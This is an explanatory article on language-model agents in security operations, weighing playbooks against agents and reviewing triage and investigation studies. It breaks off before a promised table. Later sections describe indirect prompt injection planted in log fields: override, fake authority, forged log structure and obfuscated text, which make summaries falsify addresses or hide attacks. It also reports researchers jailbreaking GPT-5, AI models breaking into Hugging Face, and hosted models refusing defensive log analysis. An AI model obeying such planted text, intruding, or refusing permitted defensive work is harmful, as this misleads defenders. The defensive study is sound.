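# Language-model agents in security orchestration and incident response: how to deploy them, how they are hijacked, and how to limit the damage

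## Security operations centres, automated playbooks and language-model agents

Security operations is the work of watching an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responding to them. Software has long done part of this work by following fixed rules. Companies are now adding language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read security data, decide what to look at next and operate other software. Some of these agents only summarise alerts for human staff, while others can isolate a machine from the network, disable an account or change a firewall. Attackers write much of what these agents read, because the logs of an attack record what the attacker typed and sent. This text may reach an agent that has an administrator's powers.

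A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that handles an organisation's security alerts and incidents. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how a SOC is usually divided into four tiers. Junior analysts in tier 1 sort incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 passes up, tier 3 handles major incidents and looks for intruders that no alert has caught, and tier 4 manages the centre. The paper puts labour at 80% of a SOC's budget and cites industry estimates of a worldwide shortage of between 1.8 and 4 million security staff. Much of the junior work is dismissing false alarms, which wears analysts out and makes a real attack easier to miss, so there is interest in automating it.

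### One alert, from log to containment

Suppose somebody signs in to a company's remote-access service at 02:14 as an accounts clerk, from a country where she has never worked. At 02:31 the office computer used in that session, ACC-PC-14, downloads a program from an unfamiliar web address.

Both acts leave records. The sign-in service logs the time, the username, the caller's network address and whether the password was right. On the computer, endpoint detection and response software (EDR) records the name of the downloaded file, the web address it came from and the program that fetched it. EDR runs on each of an organisation's computers, and it can also cut a machine off from the network or run commands on it. The logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity are called telemetry. The company's own systems established some of this information, such as the time, but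 an outsider chose the username tried, the web address and the file name. Fields that an outsider chooses are called attacker-controlled fields, and a fixed script handles them very differently from a language model.

Neither record means much alone, so a security information and event management system (SIEM) joins them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre released jointly with US agencies, defines a SIEM as a system that collects log data from across a network into one place and analyses it using rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity. One product may label a network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and two logs kept in different time zones will put the sign-in and the download hours apart unless somebody aligns them. Once the logs are consistent, the company can write a rule that raises an alert when a sign-in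 from a new country comes less than an hour before a download whose fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, matches known malware. Loosening the rule would catch more attacks but overwhelm the analysts with false alarms, while tightening it would let attacks through unnoticed.

The alert reaches a tier 1 analyst, who does triage, which means deciding whether it is a real attack and how urgent it is. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes an adverse event, which is any event with a negative consequence, from an incident, which actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks the law or security policy. To decide whether an adverse event has become an incident, the analyst checks whether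 the clerk is travelling, whether anyone else has signed in from that address and what the downloaded program has done since. The guide advises against handling incidents in order of arrival. The order should depend on how critical the machine is and how far the attacker has got.

Here the clerk is at home asleep, so the analyst moves to containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading. The analyst isolates ACC-PC-14 through the EDR console and then disables the clerk's account. The intruder's program is still on the disk. Eradication means deleting it and closing the hole it came through, while recovery includes restoring the machine from a clean backup and changing passwords. Nelson and colleagues group these steps under three functions, Detect, Respond and Recover, with triage and containment both under Respond. Containment disrupts work even when it is the right decision,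 since the clerk cannot work in the morning. If the machine had been a payment server, nobody could have paid the company until someone reconnected it.

### The same response as a playbook

An experienced analyst would handle most alerts of this kind in the same way, which makes them a candidate for security orchestration, automation and response software (SOAR). SOAR software connects the other security tools and runs response steps automatically. The steps come from a playbook, a fixed sequence written in advance that runs when an alert matches. For the accounts clerk it might read:

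1. Take the username, machine name, caller's address and file fingerprint from the alert.
2. Look up the address in a list of known malicious addresses, and the fingerprint in a malware database.
3. If neither lookup finds a match, open a ticket for an analyst and stop.
4. Order the EDR to isolate the named machine.
5. Disable the named account and end its open sessions.
6. Open an incident ticket, attach the lookup results and notify the analyst on duty.

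Commercial playbooks look much like this. Microsoft gives almost the same case in its documentation for Sentinel, its combined SIEM and SOAR product: the playbook isolates the machine and blocks the account by the time the SOC learns of the incident. (The word has an older sense too. Nelson and colleagues use "playbook" for written steps that people carry out, and many organisations keep both kinds.)

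The playbook's author chose every action in it before the attack began. The alert fills in values such as a username, machine name or address, and its contents can determine which of the author's branches runs, but it cannot add a step. If an intruder tries to sign in with a whole sentence as the username, the playbook looks for an account with that name, finds none and reports an error. This is true only if the playbook treats the value as data. A badly built playbook that pastes it into a command line is open to older kinds of attack, such as command injection.

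A playbook follows fixed steps, so if normal behaviour triggers it, it will isolate a healthy machine as readily as an infected one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that SOAR software can disrupt services in this way. An attacker might also trigger the disruption on purpose. The agency therefore recommends that several groups design playbooks together, with security staff deciding what to automate, engineers and developers working out the effects on other systems, and legal or compliance experts assessing the regulatory consequences. It considers SOAR a poor fit for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team. Playbooks also cannot cover situations their writers did not foresee. Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggest concentrating on the most common incidents.

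### What an agent does with the same alert

In this field, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A tool call is a request that ordinary software carries out, such as a log search or an order to isolate a machine. The model only produces text. The software around it recognises requests in that text, runs them, appends the results to the model's input and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts around the model as tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It also lists how agents differ from earlier language-model software, including that they can pursue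 a goal nobody has fully specified.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A tool's provider supplies its name, its inputs and a plain-language description, and the model picks tools by reading the descriptions. This makes it easy to connect a SIEM, an EDR console and a ticketing system to one agent. However, the six agencies note that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a misleading description can cause a bad choice.

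Given the alert about the accounts clerk, an agent might begin by searching the SIEM for other sign-ins from the same address. Suppose it finds a 01:50 sign-in to a warehouse manager's account, which triggered no rule because no download followed. The agent looks at that account's recent activity and finds a new setting that forwards all its mail to an outside address. It isolates ACC-PC-14, disables both accounts, removes the forwarding and writes up its reasons for the analyst. The playbook would have handled the clerk's account correctly but left the warehouse manager's account open.

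| | Playbook | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Named fields of the alert | The whole alert, and any text its tools return |
| Who picks the next step | The author, in advance | The model, after each result |
| If the file is unknown and the address is not on the list | Opens a ticket and stops | Looks for other evidence |
| Second run on the same alert | Same steps | Possibly different steps |
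| What an outsider's text can change | A value inside a step, or the branch taken | Also which steps happen at all |

The agent found the second account because it could read something unexpected and act on it. The last row of the table follows from the same ability, so a deployer cannot simply keep the first result and remove the second. Restricting the agent to a few named fields and a short menu of actions makes it safer, but also makes it more like a playbook that chooses its branches better. The main design decision in any of these deployments is how much freedom to give the agent.

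### The security management plane

A playbook or an agent needs credentials to isolate a computer or disable an account, and these are seldom limited to one machine. The security management plane is the set of consoles, interfaces and credentials that an organisation uses to configure and command its defences. It includes the EDR console, the SIEM's administration pages, the firewall manager and the directory that holds user accounts. It also includes the software that manages staff laptops and phones, since that software pushes security settings to them.

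Microsoft Intune is a widely used product of this last kind. According to the security consultancy TrustedSec's *The privileged roles nobody talks about*, an Intune administrator can run any script with the highest local privileges on every enrolled Windows machine, change firewall rules and credential policies, and factory-reset the entire fleet. TrustedSec considers the role at least equal to domain administrator, traditionally the most powerful account on a Windows network.

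In March 2026 attackers took over an Intune administrator's account at Stryker, a US medical technology company, and used it to create a new account with global rights, according to a source who spoke to BleepingComputer and is cited in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Cisco's threat researchers thought the attackers had likely reached the Intune console. From there they reportedly used its ordinary remote-wipe function, so they did not need destructive malware. Stryker reported that its medical products were unaffected, but four days after the attack it was still restoring its electronic ordering. A week after the attack the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency,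 CISA (2026), urged organisations to give each administrative role the fewest permissions it needs and to require a second administrator's approval for device wiping and changes to scripts or roles.

The Stryker attackers misused a human administrator's account. An agent with the same role has the same power, and an attacker may not need to steal its password to misuse it.

### Indirect prompt injection

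Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in data that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. Suppose someone asks a model to summarise fifty restaurant reviews, and one reviewer has added a line asking any AI system that reads the page to end its answer with the word "pineapple". The model returns a fair summary of the food and the service, followed by "pineapple". The reviewer had no access to the model, and the person who asked for the summary never saw the added line.

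Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in the same input. Before each call, the surrounding software joins the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and any data the tools have returned into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The model then predicts what should come next. A standard model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell where a piece of text came from or how much authority it carries. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse". Developers can mark untrusted data and train models to give it less weight, which helps. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the training produces a strong tendency without guaranteeing that the model will follow it.

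Databases once had a similar weakness: text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text through separate channels, much as a playbook keeps its steps apart from the values in an alert. A language model has no such separate channels. Xu and colleagues cite security analyses suggesting that prompt injection may be a permanent structural weakness, and that builders should therefore design systems to withstand some remaining confusion between instructions and data. Even if the weakness is permanent, injection can still be rare in a given model, and rates measured on older models are a poor guide to current ones.

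 Neither point settles how often an attack will succeed against a particular agent, which only testing can show.

In the restaurant review example, the damage is limited to a stray word, but a model with tools can turn wrong text into wrong actions. Xu and colleagues connect this to an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting on their behalf. The 2026 guidance from six agencies gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not.

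In that example the attacker speaks to the agent directly. With indirect injection, the request can instead arrive inside the data the agent reads. For a SOC agent, that data includes the attacker-controlled fields of every log it opens, even the username that a stranger typed at a sign-in page. Planted text can also mislead the model with false evidence, without giving any order. When the text does give an order and the model obeys, the agent is hijacked, meaning that it follows an attacker's instructions while using its own valid credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that the agent's actions then appear in the audit logs under a trusted identity, so they look legitimate and the SOC takes longer to notice them.

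## Which steps of incident response to give to an agent

An agent can mishandle an incident even when no attacker interferes with it. It may close a real alert as harmless, or propose a clean-up that leaves the intruder a way back in. Results differ a great deal between steps, so a company needs to know how well the agent does each one on ordinary attack data before asking how an attacker could hijack it. None of the tests described here included text planted in the logs to mislead the model. The next section covers that problem.

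### What security teams use language models for

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red-team testers, who attack their own organisation to find its weak points. Each interviewee listed possible uses of a language model on an online whiteboard, without seeing anyone else's ideas, and placed them on a grid of impact against feasibility. Each then drew an ideal workflow and argued against it. The researchers noted whether each claim came from practice or expectation.

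The interviewees named 15 uses. They rated report writing and summaries of new threats high on both impact and feasibility, and several already relied on a model to explain logs from unfamiliar equipment. They thought incident analysis would have a high impact but was not yet feasible, and most wanted a model to assist with triage but not make the decisions. A few organisations had gone further. One SOC had built a tool to examine more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters. An international company with more than 150,000 employees had automated parts of its response, including triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which are raised when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

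Opinions also depended on the kind of product. One chief information security officer was happy with the assistants that vendors build into their tools, such as Microsoft Security Copilot and Splunk AI, because they write SIEM queries from plain-language requests. Others had tried general chat models for the same job and often got incorrect queries.

The interviewees reported perceptions rather than measurements, and the earliest interviews describe models that are now almost two years old. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees may also blame the wrong cause when a model fails. Still, their greatest worry was consistently over-reliance, meaning that staff stop checking what the model tells them, ahead of hallucination and data leaks. One said they had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

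### Triage

How well a model can tell a real alert from a false one depends heavily on whether it has to find the evidence itself. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the relevant traffic, and asked whether each was genuine. GPT-5 (August 2025) was right on 98 of 100 alerts in one set and 34 of 35 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was right on 96 and 31. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right on 75 and 18, mostly because it mistook false alarms for attacks.

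In a working SOC, an agent has to find the relevant evidence itself. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this harder case in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded company logs through a live SIEM, took 1,247 of the resulting alerts and gave an agent one alert at a time, with search tools but no evidence. Of these alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. The researchers used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and arranged it in five common ways, from a single pass with at most three tool calls to several investigations that voted on the answer. The single pass did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst arrangement dismissed 70.2%.

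One agent could search up to five times, choosing each search after seeing the last result. When none of its searches returned anything, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelt a machine name, but the agents tended to treat it as evidence that the alert was harmless. This mistake is hard to notice because most alerts are harmless. Across the five arrangements, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones.

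Asking the model to check its own work did not help. In one arrangement, the model changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79 new ones. In most of these reversals, the model had no new evidence and was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA to address these failures. One agent plans the searches and another runs them. The planner must propose a verdict and cite its evidence. A third agent, which sees the evidence but not the planner's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A fourth makes the decision. It may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was sufficiently complete. Otherwise it orders another round. Using the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

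That is a large improvement, but the test favored AIDA. The researchers designed it after studying failures on these same alerts. The sample is also lopsided, because two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only five attacks, or 2.2%, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known to write that playbook in advance, and on another network the same rules might fire constantly on broken links. Still, the result does not show how well AIDA would do on a company's own alerts.

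A company can reasonably let an agent escalate alerts alone, since an analyst still reviews whatever it escalates. Letting it close alerts alone is riskier, because a closed alert may get no further review. Before allowing this, the company should run the agent beside its analysts and count the real attacks it would have closed. Checking a random sample of closures afterwards is worthwhile but catches only common errors. If one closure in a thousand hides an attack, staff would have to re-examine about 3,000 closures for a 95% chance of finding one.

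### Gathering context

Someone has to collect the facts around an alert before anyone can judge it, and this is slow for a person. It is fairly safe to give to an agent because it only requires reading.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, measured how much the collected facts matter. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of logs from a web server, once during an attack that included password guessing and once during a quiet period. In the baseline, a model received the alert and a short statistical summary of the network events, and had to classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain. In the full workflow, the model first chose from a list of prepared searches and could add one of its own. Ordinary software ran the searches, then the model summarised the results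 in a second call and, in a third, gave the verdict or asked for one more round.

They ran each version 100 times on each set of logs with four small models. Without the searches, no model ever called the attack malicious. With them, the results were:

| Model | Attack logs judged malicious | Quiet logs judged benign | Quiet logs judged uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 94% | 89% | 10% |
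| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B (2025) | 95% | 85% | 14% |

GPT-5-mini caught every attack but never cleared a quiet period, so it would have closed no alerts for the analysts. A company that measured only detection would have ranked it first. The four models performed differently with identical instructions, so each new model needs its own test. The experiment covers only one rather noisy attack, with 286 failed logins against one user, so it provides little evidence about subtler attacks.

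Logs also leave out a lot of what an analyst knows. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. About half of the interviewees blamed such errors on their own organisations, which had not given the model the right data. An agent investigating the accounts clerk's sign-in would need the travel calendar and the list of company machines as much as the SIEM, and connecting those sources may take longer than choosing the model.

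### Investigation

Triage ends with a yes or no, while an investigation has to establish what the intruder did, in what order and on which machines. In their second test, Jajodia and colleagues took 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts and split them into 229 questions, which they reworded to avoid giving away the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in 5.

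GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered another 19.2% wrongly, so more than half of its failures were visible. GPT-5 gave up on 0.4%, ran out of turns on 3.9% and answered 14.9% wrongly. It failed far less often, but about three-quarters of its failures were confident wrong answers. One error can also cause others. If an agent fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic, it also gets every later question about that document wrong.

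Newer models do better still on a similar exercise. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models a public set of Splunk logs and 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. The whole run with Opus 4.8 cost $28.80 in model use and paid lookups. Spending more did not reliably improve the answers. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, for example, raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%.

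The dataset dates from 2017, however, and its answers have long been public. When the researchers took away the logs and every tool, Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points from the questions alone, against 14.6% for Fable 5, so part of Opus's lead may come from memorized answers. On 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received the answers to earlier questions, which made the work easier than starting from a bare alert. A deployer can repeat the no-tools check on any public test in an afternoon. A high score is less trustworthy if the model also does well without the logs.

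*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on something closer to a real intrusion. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, attacked ten cloud machines over real network connections and took a snapshot of each disk. Only 30 to 40% of the attack steps set off an alert, and the rest left only changes in files and settings. Each of 23 models received the snapshot and the alerts, then had to write a report describing the intrusion and a plan for fixing it. Three models graded the reports against 280 checks written by security experts. Small differences in rank mean little, because the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the graders, and Alibaba's own Qwen models were among those tested.

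Opus 4.7 scored 79.0% on detection. On average, the models scored 75.4% on the intruder's programs, files and network addresses, but 58.8% on persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an intruder return after a restart or a clean-up. The models followed the alerts they had and seldom searched the rest of the disk. They still beat a conventional scanner, which scored 43.6% on programs and files and 2.1% on persistence.

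Agents perform much worse when they have no alert to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a test by Chona and colleagues in which the leading models of the time did very badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without any hint. For now, an agent is much more useful for following up a lead than for finding one. An analyst who receives an agent's findings should check which machines, accounts and time periods it never examined. The agent's list of tool calls is a more reliable record of this than its written summary.

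### Writing queries, detection rules and playbooks

Each SIEM has its own search language, and translating questions into it takes up much of a junior analyst's time. Language models do this translation well. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes a query-writing system that scored more than twice as high as the models it was compared with, in tests on data from working SOCs. The survey of agentic security cites another system, by Schwartz and colleagues, that turns threat reports into detection rules for cloud services. Its rules reached 92% precision and 98% recall, and most of them compiled into queries a company could run.

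A query that runs but searches for the wrong thing is more dangerous than one with a syntax error, because it returns nothing instead of an error and, as the triage test showed, an agent may take an empty result to mean safety. The software around the agent can reduce this risk by reporting rejected queries differently from empty results, and by checking that the machine name and time window exist in the logs. Eilertsen and colleagues also restricted each of the model's own queries to a single read-only statement covering a fixed time window and returning only a few rows.

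Detection rules need more care because they keep running after the model has finished. A security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model had mixed up products when writing rules because it didn't know the products in detail. An engineer can check whether a rule is too loose or too tight before switching it on by running it over several weeks of old logs, including logs from a known attack.

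A model can also draft playbooks, which may be its most underrated use. Interviewees saw promise in having a model search existing playbooks for risks that the writers had overlooked, provided that a person stayed responsible. A finished playbook runs the same steps every time (section 1), so people can look for the model's mistakes before an attack begins. One analyst said their SOC already required at least two people to approve a playbook before its release. A company that follows this rule gets much of the benefit of a model without using one during a live incident.

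### Containment

Practitioners disagreed about whether to automate containment. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that it was too risky. Another thought that acting late was the greater danger, and that wrongly locking an account was a minor problem because an administrator could unlock it the next day. The chief information security officers in the study said that billions of alerts a day made automation essential. A SOC manager worried that a model might block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server.

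The case for speed has grown stronger since those interviews began. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it described as faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had already suffered such an attack in July, and found that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its servers, and the intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) puts the number of automated actions in the tens of thousands. OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more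 capable one it had not yet released. The security training organisation SANS reports that OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability at the time.

A playbook, however, can isolate a machine as quickly as an agent can, so the agent is faster only in cases that no playbook covers. People may also cause the delay. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its staff learned of the attack later than they could have.

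Much of the disagreement among the practitioners disappears once the action and the machine are named. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, D the net damage avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of the disruption if the alert is false. Acting at once pays when

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D).

Suppose acting at once on a real intrusion saves $20,000. If locking a clerk's account by mistake costs $200 in lost work, the company should lock it whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If isolating a payment server by mistake costs $100,000, the company should isolate it only when that chance is above about 83%. A company can therefore reasonably tolerate mistaken account locks and still be wary of isolating a critical server.

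p is the weak point of the calculation. An agent can state its confidence as a number, as the model did with every summary in Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow, but that number is only more text from the model. A company should instead estimate p from its own records, by counting how many of the agent's last few hundred "malicious" verdicts on this type of alert were correct.

There is little evidence on how well agents contain intrusions. None of the tests described here let a model act on a live network. The closest measure is the planning score in Wang and colleagues' test, where all 23 models scored lower for planning than for detection. Opus 4.7 scored 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5, also from 2026, scored 36.0% for planning and 70.7% for detection. No model fully detected and fixed the problems on any of the ten machines. The plans usually began correctly, by stopping the malicious process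 or deleting the planted file, but omitted later steps such as revoking stolen credentials or checking that the business service still worked. In the clerk's case, such a plan would isolate ACC-PC-14 and delete the downloaded program, but her stolen password would still open the remote-access service.

An incomplete plan is dangerous because it makes the incident look finished. A fixed checklist can partly make up for this if ordinary software keeps the ticket open, whatever the agent proposes, until someone has changed the exposed passwords and confirmed that the service is running. Until better evidence exists, an agent should propose containment actions but carry them out alone only when they are narrow and easy to undo. The section on approvals covers which actions meet that test and how a person should approve the others.

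### Reporting

Analysts dislike writing incident reports, and one engineer in the interview study said the quality varies as a result. Models are well suited to the job because the facts are already in the ticket. Another engineer, whose SOC was testing automated report text, doubted in the interview that customers would accept the quality, but later wrote to Thurner and colleagues that the tool had gone into production.

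Reporting is a sensible step to give an agent first, because an error there does the least immediate harm. But a report also repeats errors from earlier steps. If the agent missed the warehouse manager's account during the investigation, its report will describe an attack on one account in clear and orderly prose, and the people cleaning up will work from that description. Interviewees noticed that models give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, and some said that explanations and source references can make staff trust a wrong answer more. One manager said that the review comes to feel unnecessary, somebody skips it once, and then skipping it becomes a habit.

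A useful safeguard is to have software copy the times, machine names and actions directly from the logs. The model then writes only the narrative around them, and the reviewer has much less text to check.

### When the model refuses to read the logs

A language model that triages security data for Hugging Face's detection system helped the company notice the intrusion. Staff then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

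The responders first sent the logs to leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face's own account does not name the blocked models, but a newsletter article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials it referred to inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident, and adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

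Tests from the same year found the same problem outside Hugging Face. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one of the ten machines had been infected by a malicious software package, and Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at it and produced no report. The purely defensive Splunk questions triggered refusals in 5 of 93 attempts with Fable 5 and in 2 with Opus 4.8. Jajodia and colleagues got policy errors from GPT-5 and bypassed them with a known jailbreak prompt, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but is no basis for a company's emergency plan.

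Refusals may also depend on the customer's account. In the test by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts at a set of offensive hacking challenges. After the researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification programme, the same model solved 87.2% of the challenges, but its score on the Splunk questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The researchers do not attribute either change to verification alone, because the dates and the provider's systems may also have differed. A company that qualifies for such a programme should apply before it needs the access, then test the model again.

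A fallback model also has to work inside the agent, with the same tools and instructions. Jajodia and colleagues had to change their prompt before o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, made tool calls properly. Quality may fall too, though the evidence is mixed. In the tests on compromised machines, GLM-5.1 came close to Opus 4.7, scoring 76.3% for detection and 59.2% for planning. On the Splunk questions, GLM-5.2 earned 68.2% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 93.9%, although memorised answers may explain some of that gap.

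The best rehearsal runs the whole agent on real logs from an old incident, including the attack commands, with both the main model and the fallback model. The software around the agent should treat a refusal as a failure and page a person. If it records a refusal as an investigation with no findings, the alert may close when the logs do contain an attack. A small organisation that cannot run a large model in-house can still rely on a written procedure and an on-call analyst who has practised it recently.

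| Step | Benefit of an agent | Typical error | Cost of an error | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Clears false alarms that wear analysts out | Treats an empty search as proof of safety | A real attack gets no further review | Escalates alone; closes alone only after a trial on the company's own alerts |
| Gathering context | Collects facts from many systems in minutes | Lacks local knowledge, such as backup schedules | Usually wasted time, sometimes a wrong verdict | Acts alone, with read-only access |
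| Investigation | Follows leads quickly through large logs | Gives a confident wrong answer, or ignores places without alerts | The intruder keeps a hidden way back | Investigates alone; an analyst checks what it left out |
| Queries, rules and playbooks | Translates plain questions into search languages | Writes a query or rule that runs but looks for the wrong thing | Missed attacks for as long as the rule stays in use | Runs restricted queries alone; proposes rules and playbooks |
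| Containment | Acts within seconds in cases no playbook covers | Stops after the obvious first fix, or isolates the wrong machine | From one locked account to a halted business | Proposes; acts alone only on narrow, reversible steps |
| Reporting | Saves analysts a tedious task | Describes an incomplete investigation convincingly | Clean-up that misses part of the intrusion | Drafts; a person signs |

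## How text planted in logs changes what the agent reports

An attacker who guesses that a language model will read the logs can plant text in them addressed to the model. The agent may then call the attack harmless, leave it out of its report or blame the wrong machine. This works even on an agent that can only search logs and write reports. The next section covers agents that can also change live systems.

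### Why logs are an easy way in

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page usually has to wait for the right person's model to open it. Planting them in logs involves little waiting, because a server records every request it receives, including failed ones, and the SOC collects those records for review. The attacker doesn't need an account. One web request can carry both an attempt to break into a database and, in the field where a browser normally gives its name and version, a note claiming that the request is an authorised test. The break-in attempt triggers an alert, which leads the agent to the note.

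In August 2025 a consultant at the security company LevelBlue planted text in three kinds of log and tested three models on them. The logs recorded a web request, a failed login to a Linux server and a failed Windows login, and each contained a sentence asking the model to change the source address in its summary without mentioning the change. Every summary printed in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* gave the false address. The Windows summary also named a payroll workstation that had nothing to do with the login and advised the analyst to investigate it. The documented 20-character limit on usernames did not block the planted text, because the Windows log kept all 120 characters he tried.

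LevelBlue gives no success rate, so its examples show only that the attack is possible. They also support the safeguard from the previous section, in which software, rather than the model, copies addresses and machine names straight from the log, so the model cannot falsify them.

Logs may also hold a more dangerous version of a text than the rest of the system does. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes a test of a customer's chatbot that correctly neutralised a malicious script in its ordinary replies. The application's log still held the original script. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, it loaded the script into a browser on the server side, which gave the testers access to other cloud resources.

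Planted text has no effect until a search retrieves it for the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a log summariser that retrieves relevant entries and then describes them. The planted text, again in the browser field, was meant to make the summary give an attacker's email address as the contact for the incident. It succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs on five small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. When the collection had only 10 logs, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 100 logs and one poisoned entry, the search never retrieved that entry, so the 0% success rate doesn't show that the models resisted the attack. In other large collections, the text reached the model every time and the attack still failed.

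Investigations deliberately produce small collections of records. For example, an agent following up the accounts clerk's alert would search for every sign-in from one address. The search might return a dozen records, and the attacker would have chosen the username in all of them.

### Which kinds of text work, and on which tasks

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared four kinds of planted text on three tasks with four levels of defence. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, and synthetic logs that imitated the fields of two public datasets. Each of the 48 combinations had 200 logs, 120 of which recorded an attack such as password guessing or an attempt to run commands on a server. The researchers planted one piece of text in one attacker-controlled field of each of those 120 logs and left the other 80 unchanged.

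A direct override is an instruction to the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A claim of authority is a fake note from the SOC, for example that an administrator has already cleared the entry. Forged structure copies the markers for the end of a log and adds a false verdict after them. The obfuscated text was an ordinary override with a label that made it look encoded, meant to confuse keyword filters.

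The model had to label each log as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. An attack on the label succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign. An attack on the summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the malicious activity or concluded that the log was harmless. An attack on the recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

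The undefended version gave the model a one-line description of its role and the raw log. The second version wrapped each field in labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter and limited the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The table gives the attack success rate for the undefended version, then for the fourth, which had the lowest average.

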